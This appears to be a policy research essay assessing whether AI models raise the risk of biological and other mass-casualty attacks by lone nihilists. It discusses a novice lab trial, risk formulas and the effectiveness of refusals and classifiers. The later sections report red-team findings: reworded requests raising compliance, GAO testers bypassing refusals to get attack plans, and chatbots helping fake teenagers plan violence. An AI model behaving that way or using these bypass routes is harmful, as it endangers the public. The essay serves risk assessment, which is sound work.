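Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the results statistically, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after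 seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

Small gains could also compound. If a project required three tasks and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. This assumes that success in one task is unrelated to success in the next, which is doubtful because a careful person tends to do well at all of them. The trial measured a three-task sequence directly and found no sign of such a gain, though its results only barely rule out one as large as 2.7 times.

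### Why the comparison group needs the internet

Nearly seven in ten beginners with AI learned to grow cells, but so did more than half of the internet group, who used search engines, websites and videos. The difference of 13.5 percentage points is the estimate of what AI added. Without the internet group for comparison, the result would look alarming, because a reader might credit AI with all of the learning.

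The comparison would also be misleading if the internet group secretly used AI. Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Only four people in that group reported using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Web searches today often show AI-written answers that the user didn't ask for, so the trial's internet group represents an older internet. That group is the right comparison for measuring AI's total effect, but measuring the risk added by one more model would require a comparison group with access to rival models.

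### What developers found in later models

The trial ended in August 2025, and the models have improved since. Two months before it ended, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework, and that the company was worried about uplift to novices. OpenAI now places its current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at that level for biology and chemistry, according to the November 2026 system card quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

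Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if its help could replace or greatly speed up the work of experts, including on novel weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2.

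The evidence behind these verdicts doesn't clearly show that AI can already take a beginner all the way to a weapon. Anthropic has said that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities unavailable elsewhere. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, for such weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model may make each stage noticeably easier while the user still fails at one of them.

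Developers may also choose the stricter category because they can't rule the danger out, so the classification isn't an estimate of how many beginners would succeed. Assessments differ between new models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than its largest models, would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

The latest results don't suggest a sudden jump in biological ability. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. In another test, a model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers. A version without safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance. So models can do some specialist computing themselves, which matters for a user who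 could not follow an explanation of it.

OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to imitate an early-stage adversary without specialised knowledge. They gave short, open-ended prompts to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards, to see whether it would suggest dangerous ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the model struggled to combine known concepts into "creative or novel biothreat scenarios".

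This is only mildly reassuring, because a beginner does not need an original idea if a known threat would work. Experts pretending to be ignorant still recognise which answers are worth pursuing, so they may steer the conversation better than a real beginner, and the exercise could overstate the danger. But a persistent user might try for much longer than two invited experts.

None of these later findings comes from beginners working in a laboratory. They give good reason to think that the Active Site trial understates what a current model could add, but they don't show by how much.

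### Can AI replace practice?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, while a beginner with the same recipe has to guess. Laboratory work requires a lot of this judgement, which scientists traditionally learn by working beside someone who has it. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, even a model that can explain every textbook may not help an untrained person much.

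Amodei thinks a model could get round the obstacle by helping a person of average ability throughout the work, over weeks or months. He compares this to technical support, where someone who knows little about computers fixes a complicated fault by describing what happens and following the next suggestion. On this view, the user needs much less experience because the model supplies the judgement whenever something goes wrong.

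The Active Site trial gave one group almost exactly this kind of help. Participants in this AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day. Their belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. In one task, the models frequently gave incorrect details that misled people.

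Supporters of Amodei's view can answer that the participants were not very good at using the models. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph that could have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

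The trial also gave sceptics a reason to doubt the importance of tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet most of the internet group managed it. Experts had overestimated the barrier for that skill, with or without AI. But the central tasks as a whole were harder than the researchers had expected. Tacit knowledge therefore shouldn't be treated as a single barrier, because some of it is easy to pick up from videos and some may remain difficult even with a very good adviser.

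Developers are now testing models on evidence that a beginner would struggle to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine laboratory work. OpenAI argues that tests built from the clean charts and images in published papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. A model that handled those well would give a beginner help closer to that of an experienced colleague, but the beginner would still lack manual skill.

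Automation might also remove the need for a person to do the lab work. Turner describes an evaluation by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks, which involved modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes, with no guidance once it had started. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know what result would indicate a worrying level of help.

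The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a lone attacker does not have. He would have to buy the machines, which would be expensive, or pay a company that owned them, whose staff might ask what the work was for. Automation therefore helps people in laboratories before it helps anyone working at home. It could eventually help beginners much more if such services became cheap and ran with little human attention, because they would do the hands-on work that advice alone does not replace.

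### From paid volunteers to a nihilistic attacker

The participants in the Active Site trial differed from a nihilistic attacker in many ways. As the table shows, some of these differences would make the trial's completion rate of about 6% too high as an estimate of an attacker's chance of making a weapon, and others would make it too low.

| Feature of the trial | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|
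| Hourly pay, and a bonus for completing the study | Too high, because an unpaid attacker can give up more easily |
| A laboratory with equipment and materials provided | Too high, because an attacker must obtain them |
| Safety training and staff on site | Too high, because an attacker may injure himself or attract attention |
| Mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields | Too high for most teenagers |
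| Separate, partly simplified tasks with a harmless virus | Too high, because a weapon requires more than these tasks |
| Models without safety classifiers | Too high for someone using a well-protected chatbot |
| Eight weeks, with no study outside the sessions | Too low for an attacker with more time |
| No help from other people | Too low for an attacker with a skilled accomplice |
| Models from mid-2025 | Too low for an attacker using current models |

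The effect of an attacker's mental state is harder to judge. A severely depressed or delusional person would probably find it more difficult to concentrate, keep records and respond sensibly to repeated failure, so the trial's figure would be too high for them. But a fixation can keep someone working at a problem long after a paid volunteer would have given up. The Finnish teenager who questioned ChatGPT for months before stabbing three girls was persistent in this way, although his task was much easier.

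Most of these errors concern the chance of success and need not affect uplift in the same way. If lacking equipment halved an attacker's chance of success both with and without AI, AI would still multiply that chance by the same amount. The trial could get the multiplier wrong if AI helped more or less with the parts the researchers left out than with the parts they tested. For example, a model might explain how to organise a project but be unable to make a supplier accept an order.

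Paying participants may have completely hidden one possible effect of AI, which is to keep people from giving up. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so very few had the chance to lose interest and stop. Outside a trial, getting stuck early may be the most common reason for giving up, and the AI group was more likely to begin the tasks and get past the early steps. AI might therefore make a larger difference to an unpaid, impatient person than the trial suggests. However, both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so there is no direct evidence that AI made the work easier to bear.

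Amodei thinks part of the best objection to his argument is that most disturbed people may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. The trial gives this objection some support, since 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the central tasks in about 150 hours of work in a supplied laboratory. A typical nihilistic attacker, working alone, unpaid and without a laboratory, would very probably do worse. The objection is much weaker for an unusual attacker who has scientific training, money and years to work on the weapon.

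The people Anthropic has caught seeking risky help are closer to that second description. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that they included several scientists and state-backed research groups. When SecureBio tested earlier OpenAI models, it was also most concerned about the models helping experts with sophisticated planning. This doesn't prove that beginners never try, since a company may have more reason to investigate a scientist with a detailed question than a teenager whose crude request its model has already refused. But people with training also have more to gain from advanced advice, because they can understand, check and use it.

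AI probably increases an untrained person's very small chance of succeeding alone, but nobody has measured well by how much. The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models greatly multiply the chance of success in basic laboratory tasks, though current models may well do better. An attacker with some relevant education would have a higher chance to begin with and could use AI's help more effectively, so he would be the greater worry even if AI multiplied his chance by less.

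### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

These results mainly concern biology and don't carry over directly to other weapons. A contagious agent can reproduce after an attacker releases it, so the harm does not depend entirely on how much he makes. Montague (2023) treats the capacity to spread as one of three properties a biological agent needs to threaten a global catastrophe. Chemicals and radioactive materials do not reproduce, so harming more people generally requires more material or a more effective way to expose them to it.

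AI could help someone understand the chemistry of a chemical weapon, which is why the developers' thresholds cover these weapons, but it can't supply the ingredients or a safe place to handle them. Most recorded CBRN attacks have involved chemicals, which suggests that more people could carry out small chemical attacks, but a larger attack depends on production and delivery as well as knowledge. A lone attacker with AI's help is therefore more likely to carry out a small chemical attack than to start an epidemic, but much less likely to carry out a chemical attack that kills thousands of people.

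A radiological weapon requires radioactive material. Better instructions do little for someone who can't get it, and someone who already has it, such as an employee at a site that uses it, may not need much instruction. AI would probably help most with planning how to get the material, which is protected by guards, locks and records.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest for a lone attacker to acquire. A future model might work out some of the classified knowledge, but the user would still need fissile material, which takes an industrial programme to produce.

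## How do rare motives and wider ability combine into a risk?

The danger of giving untrained people more ability depends on how many of them want to use it to cause harm. If many do, even a small increase would be dangerous. Amodei suggests that people who are able to carry out a mass killing are less likely than average to want to. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, and a promising career that they would lose by committing mass murder.

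AI could break this link without changing what anybody wants. If everyone had the ability, then everyone with the motive would have it too.

One difficulty is that terrorists are often fairly well educated, as Krueger and Malečková found. Amodei replies that this is a selection effect, because people who succeed at a hard attack will be capable even if most people with the motive are not. This explains why successful attackers are educated, but not why Palestinian students and professionals supported armed attacks more than the unemployed did, since expressing support in a poll takes no special ability. However, those people had a political cause, so they are a poor guide to nihilists.

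### Joy and Bostrom

Amodei took the idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were endangering humanity. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected individuals and small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies without large facilities or rare materials. Amodei calls the essay prescient but rejects its remedy, which was to give up whole areas of research.

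The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from causing harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

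Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Nihilists are only some of them. The other motives he mentions are ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that many cities would be destroyed, because somebody in a large enough population will choose almost any given action, however self-defeating. A technology harder to use could be just as dangerous if each use did more harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because a single success would be enough.

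Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data. He argues that only extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance of everyone, could protect the world against every technology of this kind. He accepts that such a system could make totalitarian rule easier.

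### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the motive and the ability combine:

expected attacks a year = N × m × a × t × s

Here N is the number of people, m is the share who have the motive, and a is the share of them who are able to make a serious attempt. For someone with both the motive and the ability, t is the chance of making an attempt in a given year, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The negative correlation between motive and ability lowers a. If one person in 1,000 had the ability, but only one in 10,000 of those with the motive did, the correlation would cut the number of attacks to a tenth of what it would be if motive and ability were unrelated.

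The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves. A country has 100 million adults, of whom one in a million, or 100 people, wants to commit such an attack. Of those who are also able to, 1% make a serious attempt each year, and 10% of attempts succeed. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of successful attacks in that time.

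| Share of motivated people who are able | Motivated people | Expected attacks in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |

Doubling the number of motivated people adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk when ability is rare, but almost nine points when one in ten of them is able. So even if affluence doubled the number of nihilists, and there is no good evidence that it does, the added risk would be tiny until ability had spread.

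If ability spread so far that all 100 people had it, and half of their attempts succeeded, the country could expect five attacks in ten years. The chance of at least one would be 99.3%. Doubling the number of motivated people would then double the expected number of attacks, but it could hardly raise the chance of at least one.

Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue against relying on efforts to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the chance of that is 10% if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and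 5% if it covers six.

Ćirković, an astronomer who has replied to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. The worked example supports this idea more than Bostrom's estimate does. If one in ten motivated people is able, halving the number of motivated people would cut the ten-year chance from 9.5% to 4.9%. But deradicalisation usually means drawing people away from a doctrine, and nihilists may not hold one.

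### Chains of difficult steps

The formula treats success as a single number, although making a biological weapon takes many steps. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model the steps separately, and an actor has to succeed at all of them. The chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail and strong ones nearly always succeed. There are far more weak actors than strong ones.

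Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a longer chain reduces weak actors' overall chance much more than strong actors'. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 strong actors with a 90% chance of success at each step and a million weak ones with a 10% chance each try once. With ten steps, about 35 strong actors would succeed (100 × 0.9¹⁰) and almost certainly no weak ones (1,000,000 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0001). With two steps, 81 strong actors and 10,000 weak ones would succeed. Successful weak actors begin to outnumber successful strong ones when the chain shrinks from five steps to four.

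Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a powerful actor would probably be behind any biological attack, but that weaker actors could quickly become the more likely source if an attack took fewer steps. AI could have this effect by taking over some of the steps or making each one easier. If it raised the weak actors' chance of success at each of the ten steps from 10% to 50%, nearly 1,000 of them would succeed.

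They also find that the hardest step is the main limit on who succeeds. If AI made nine of the ten steps certain but left each of the million weak actors a one-in-a-million chance at the tenth, on average one of them would succeed. Average improvement across many tasks is therefore a poor measure of danger if one task remains almost impossible.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that lone attackers could not find out whether a newly designed organism would spread. In his view, this depends mostly on the organism's hosts and their surroundings, so even a superintelligent AI could not work it out from the design alone. Finding out would take a large and expensive research programme. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones.

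That figure is Montague's judgement, not a measurement. His argument covers only new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. He considers known diseases less dangerous because doctors already understand them, but an outbreak of one could still kill a great many people.

### Would impatience prevent the attacks?

Amodei concedes that most disturbed people may lack the patience for such a project. A wider objection is that people with an ability may not use it. In the worked example, if nine in ten of these people gave up before making a serious attempt, the ten-year chance would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. If the ability then spread to ten times as many people, the chance would return to 9.5%.

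Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". He argues that a loner's motives can change for any reason or no reason, and that a wish to kill as many people as possible will probably arise sooner or later and "only has to materialize once". The last point is too strong, because the motive has to arise in many people, or in one who is also able, persistent and lucky. With the invented inputs, if one in ten motivated people is able to attack, one more motivated person adds an expected 0.0001 attacks a year. Elsewhere Amodei argues more carefully that the risk adds up over millions of people and several years, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

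Some attackers are patient, as the long planning behind many of the deadliest shootings suggests, although planning a shooting seldom shows whether a person would keep repeating a failed experiment. AI systems that do more of the work themselves would reduce the patience an attack requires.

### Would they want this kind of weapon?

Another objection is that most violent people may not want to use a disease as a weapon, because it kills out of sight and indiscriminately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that al-Qaida and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. One possible reason is that a contagious disease would also kill their supporters. A lone attacker has fewer supporters to spare, and someone who hates everybody has no one he wants to spare, so this restraint is weakest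 for nihilists. The wish for an audience, which killing out of sight does not satisfy, probably holds back more of them.

Amodei replies that advances in biology may eventually allow more selective attacks, for example on people of a particular ancestry. Such attacks would appeal to racists but not to someone who wants everyone to die.

His more relevant point is that murder follows fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shooters became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology caused the change. Today's preference for guns is therefore weak evidence about what attackers will want in twenty years. Fashion could equally keep them using guns long after other weapons become available. Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaida or Islamic State, even though everyone saw what a pandemic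 could do.

A successful attack might inspire more attacks than a natural outbreak would, because others could copy the attacker. Attacks would then no longer be independent, so the calculation above would understate how many might follow the first.

New technology could also make the motive more common. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional story in which people commit atrocities in simulated worlds, compete on leaderboards for the most shocking, and gradually come to see wanting human extinction as normal. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but members of 764 already gain status through real cruelty in much the same way.

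### Patient groups with a cause

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the risk-chain paper, complain that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects governments and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

The formula partly supports this complaint. In the example, ten of the 100 motivated loners are able. Ten able groups with the same chances of attempting and succeeding would add as much risk. Real groups would probably have better chances, because they can divide the work and replace members who give up.

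Amodei uses the same fact to answer the objection that attackers would be too impatient. Ideological terrorists will spend a great deal of time and effort on an attack, as the September 11 hijackers did. This is a good reason not to rely on impatience to prevent terrorism in general, but it does not show that nihilists are patient. If groups with a cause turn out to be the main users of such weapons, Amodei will have been right about the danger but wrong to expect it mainly from disturbed loners.

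Righetti nonetheless studies loners because they are among the least likely to succeed now, so AI has the most room to change what they can do. Even if AI multiplied a loner's chance of success many times over, a well-funded group might still be the greater danger.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

Righetti has tried to estimate the inputs to a similar formula. Righetti puts the current chance at about 0.15% a year that an individual or a group of up to five, whatever their motive, will release a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The chance rises to about 1% a year in a scenario where AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. The trial of beginners in a laboratory found no effect nearly that large, though it used AI models from mid-2025.

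Both figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% for the present and from 0.15% to 13% for the scenario. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had seen Righetti's analysis, so their estimates support it less than independent ones would have.

The size of the population is the only input anyone knows well. The evidence on ability is the next best, because researchers can test it in trials, but it is still patchy. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is harder still to know whether AI is lowering them. Researchers have to estimate the chance of success from a small number of past plots, nearly all of which involved weapons that don't spread.

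The evidence is weakest for motive and the yearly chance of an attempt. Righetti combines them into one rate, the share of capable people who would try to make such a virus in a given year. Past plots involving biological agents suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million for science graduates, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests about 0.1 per million. When Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters, their answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Official records are little help because they miss plots that police stopped quietly or the plotter abandoned. Public sources list about eight American incidents involving ricin this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

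In the worked example, one person in a million has the motive, and 1% of those who also have the ability try each year. That gives 0.01 attempts a year per million people with the ability, which matches Righetti's estimate for people without a science degree but may be too high for nihilists alone. The United States had 13 to 22 known nihilistic attacks and serious plots in 2025, or roughly 0.04 to 0.06 per million people. At the example's rate, if everyone had the ability, there would be one serious attempt at a biological attack for every four to six attacks or plots like those in 2025. Very few of the known attackers showed any interest in a biological weapon.

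Righetti also disagrees with Amodei about who is likely to try. The estimated rate of attempts for people with doctorates in laboratory biology is 0.3 per million, thirty times the rate for people without a science degree. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. Both could be right, because Amodei describes who wants to kill and Righetti describes who would try to do it with a virus. Biologists might be less likely than other people to want to kill, while the few who do might be much more likely to think of using their training.

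If people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed, AI would increase the number of attempts as well as the number of people able to make them. Righetti allows for this in the AI scenario by doubling the rate for everyone except biologists. Multiplying the central estimates gives biologists about 70% of expected attacks now, but only about a fifth in the scenario, where science graduates make up most of the rest. People with no scientific degree, who include nearly all the known nihilistic attackers, would still account for a minority of expected attacks.

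Estimates of how much AI would raise the risk vary less than estimates of the risk itself. Righetti estimates about a sevenfold increase, and the reviewers estimate about a sixfold one. When inputs are multiplied together, an error in one that AI leaves unchanged affects the risk before and after by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio. A developer could therefore have a fair idea that a new ability would multiply the risk by six without knowing whether the risk was large enough to matter.

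Uncertainty about the inputs is no reason to assume the risk is low. In the earlier case where one in ten motivated people is able, a motivated share of one in a million gave a ten-year chance of 9.5%. If the share is instead equally likely to be one in ten million or one in 100,000, the midpoint in orders of magnitude is still one in a million, but the average chance rises to about 32%, because the lower share gives 1% and the higher one 63%. Better evidence that the motive is very rare would reduce that average more than pointing out that the motive is hard to measure.

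## Do refusals, filters and access checks stop this kind of attacker?

Safeguards on AI systems limit how many people who want to commit mass murder can get useful help. They can therefore reduce the risk even when nobody knows who the dangerous people are, although they don't change how many such people there are.

Every safeguard works better against some attackers than others. Most are more likely to stop a 16-year-old who opens a chatbot in a rage than a biologist who has planned for years. Known nihilistic attackers are much more like the teenager, but the biologist would be more likely to succeed with a biological weapon.

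### How models learn to refuse

An AI model first learns to predict text, and its training material may include a lot of chemistry and biology. At that stage it will continue almost any text, dangerous or not. The developer then trains it on example conversations, rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. The model learns a general tendency to refuse certain kinds of request, including some the developer didn't foresee.

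The main weakness is that the model usually has only the conversation to go on, and a legitimate researcher and a malicious one may send exactly the same question. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) argues that safety training leaves a model with two aims, to help the legitimate researcher and to refuse the malicious one.

Impulsive attackers often reveal their intentions. The alleged Florida State shooter had written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters before he asked how to make his gun ready to fire. A model that properly weighed the whole conversation would have had good reason to refuse. But a patient attacker with scientific training could ask narrow technical questions without revealing anything about himself.

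### What chatbots do when testers ask for help

*Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026, reports a test of 27 AI models by Tech Against Terrorism, the monitoring organisation that linked ChatGPT to the New Delhi explosion. Adam Hadley, who wrote the report, runs the organisation. The testers sent each model single questions, with no follow-up, covering 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. They compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

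DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that testers from Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests and judged 32% of the answers usable. The organisation itself puts the figures at almost 2,500 requests and about a third. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that 57% of the answers were full refusals and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. If none of the full refusals were usable, about three-quarters of the other answers were.

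The testers also varied the reason they gave for each request while keeping the technical content the same. Models complied with 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and with as many as 42% when they gave a different reason. An angry teenager who says what he intends would therefore be refused more often than these averages suggest.

The 32% figure is a poor guide to what that teenager would get from a popular chatbot, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and two of those were copies that other people had altered to remove the safeguards. Hadley calls the results a lower bound, since the testers never followed up or tried again after a refusal. That is reasonable for someone who keeps trying the same models, but it may not hold for most people, who use a different mix.

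A newer version of the test covers more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This rule is strict, since a model that refuses nearly everything can still fail. It makes more sense as a measure of the risk from a patient attacker, who may need only one good answer, than from an impulsive one, who may stop after the first refusal.

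The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN ran a test using personas closer in age to many nihilistic attackers. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. The test produced 720 answers, and Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls it a fairly small experiment.

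Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers, often suggesting a crisis helpline. Gizmodo describes My AI as a repackaged version of ChatGPT. If that is right, the settings and filters a company adds to a model can matter as much as the model itself.

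Companies can change those settings quickly. Meta AI helped in 97% of its answers to the CCDH, and IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 on the harms covered by Canada's online safety law. When they sent all four the same request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, Claude refused every version, Google's Gemini supplied the harmful content and ChatGPT fell in between. The CCDH used different requests, so the two tests aren't a clean comparison of Meta AI before and after its changes.

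Skilled testers still got past the leading companies' safeguards. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says all four refused, removed information or suspended accounts at some point. The investigators bypassed these measures and got a workable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each chatbot in under 12 hours. None of the information was new, but GAO thinks putting it together would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

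An attacker with a workable plan still has much to do to carry it out. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI alone will make them succeed.

### Conventional weapons and CBRN

Most of these tests concerned guns, knives, bombs and the choice of targets, subjects that developers generally restrict less than biological weapons. Hadley complains that the US government's agreements to test models before release cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons but include no separate testing for terrorism. Developers have some reason for these priorities, since a chatbot adds little to what most people know about knives, and a stricter filter would block requests from cooks, hunters and crime novelists.

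The results therefore don't show how often a chatbot would help with a pathogen, but they give some reason to doubt that CBRN safeguards are strict throughout. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what was publicly available online. Hadley counts explosives together with CBRN weapons, so the figure doesn't show how many of those answers concerned biology.

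### Why filters for extremism can miss nihilists

Filters for extremist content mostly look for names, slogans and other signs of an ideology, so they can catch a jihadist or a neo-Nazi who talks about his cause. A nihilistic attacker is more likely to mention a dead school shooter by first name, or to say that he hates everyone and wants to die, but thousands of harmless teenagers say similar things.

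Some safety tests also overlook attackers who express no ideology. The CCDH's prompts included hints such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and incel vocabulary. A chatbot could learn to react to those hints and still help a boy who gives no reason for wanting to attack his school.

Some conversations in the Elevate benchmark, the Christchurch Call Foundation's test of 11 chatbots, begin with a grievance, which is closer to how a nihilist might talk. According to Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the team writes opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, and specialists, including people who help others leave extremist movements, check that they are realistic. An AI system then plays the user in a long conversation with each chatbot, and judges score the result. Windeler and Rice wanted long conversations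 because earlier studies had found that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

Elevate measures whether a chatbot might strengthen someone's wish to attack, not how much it would help with a weapon. According to Jankowicz, its most basic requirement is that a chatbot avoid what the team calls ideological escalation. This is harder to apply to a user who has contempt for people but no ideology, because judges would have to decide whether agreeing that everyone is worthless counts as escalation.

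Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend that developers test for each type of attacker separately and publish the results. They also recommend that AI companies and social media platforms routinely share warning signs. GIFCT, an industry body that works against online terrorism, set up a group for this in early 2026, and the leading AI developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Czerwinsky and Macdonald would include researchers and people who work in violence prevention in these exchanges, because they often know the small websites that are unlikely to join.

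Sharing is probably the more valuable of the two proposals against nihilistic attackers, because the evidence about them tends to be scattered. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's mass-shooting game, her membership of a gore forum and her ban from ChatGPT for breaking OpenAI's rules were each worrying, but much more so together. But the more information companies share, the more they reveal about users who have done nothing wrong.

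For biological weapons, a developer can filter by subject instead of by user, so it doesn't have to recognise nihilists. The filter blocks instructions that would help make a weapon, no matter who asks for them.

### Classifiers for dangerous subjects

Developers filter by subject mainly with classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built one of the best-known systems. The team wrote rules about what to allow and block, used an AI model to produce many examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

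In an automated test, 86% of attempts to extract forbidden information from an unprotected model succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were running. Anthropic then invited the public to try to beat them, and a few people got through every stage within days. So classifiers make dangerous answers much harder to obtain, but not impossible.

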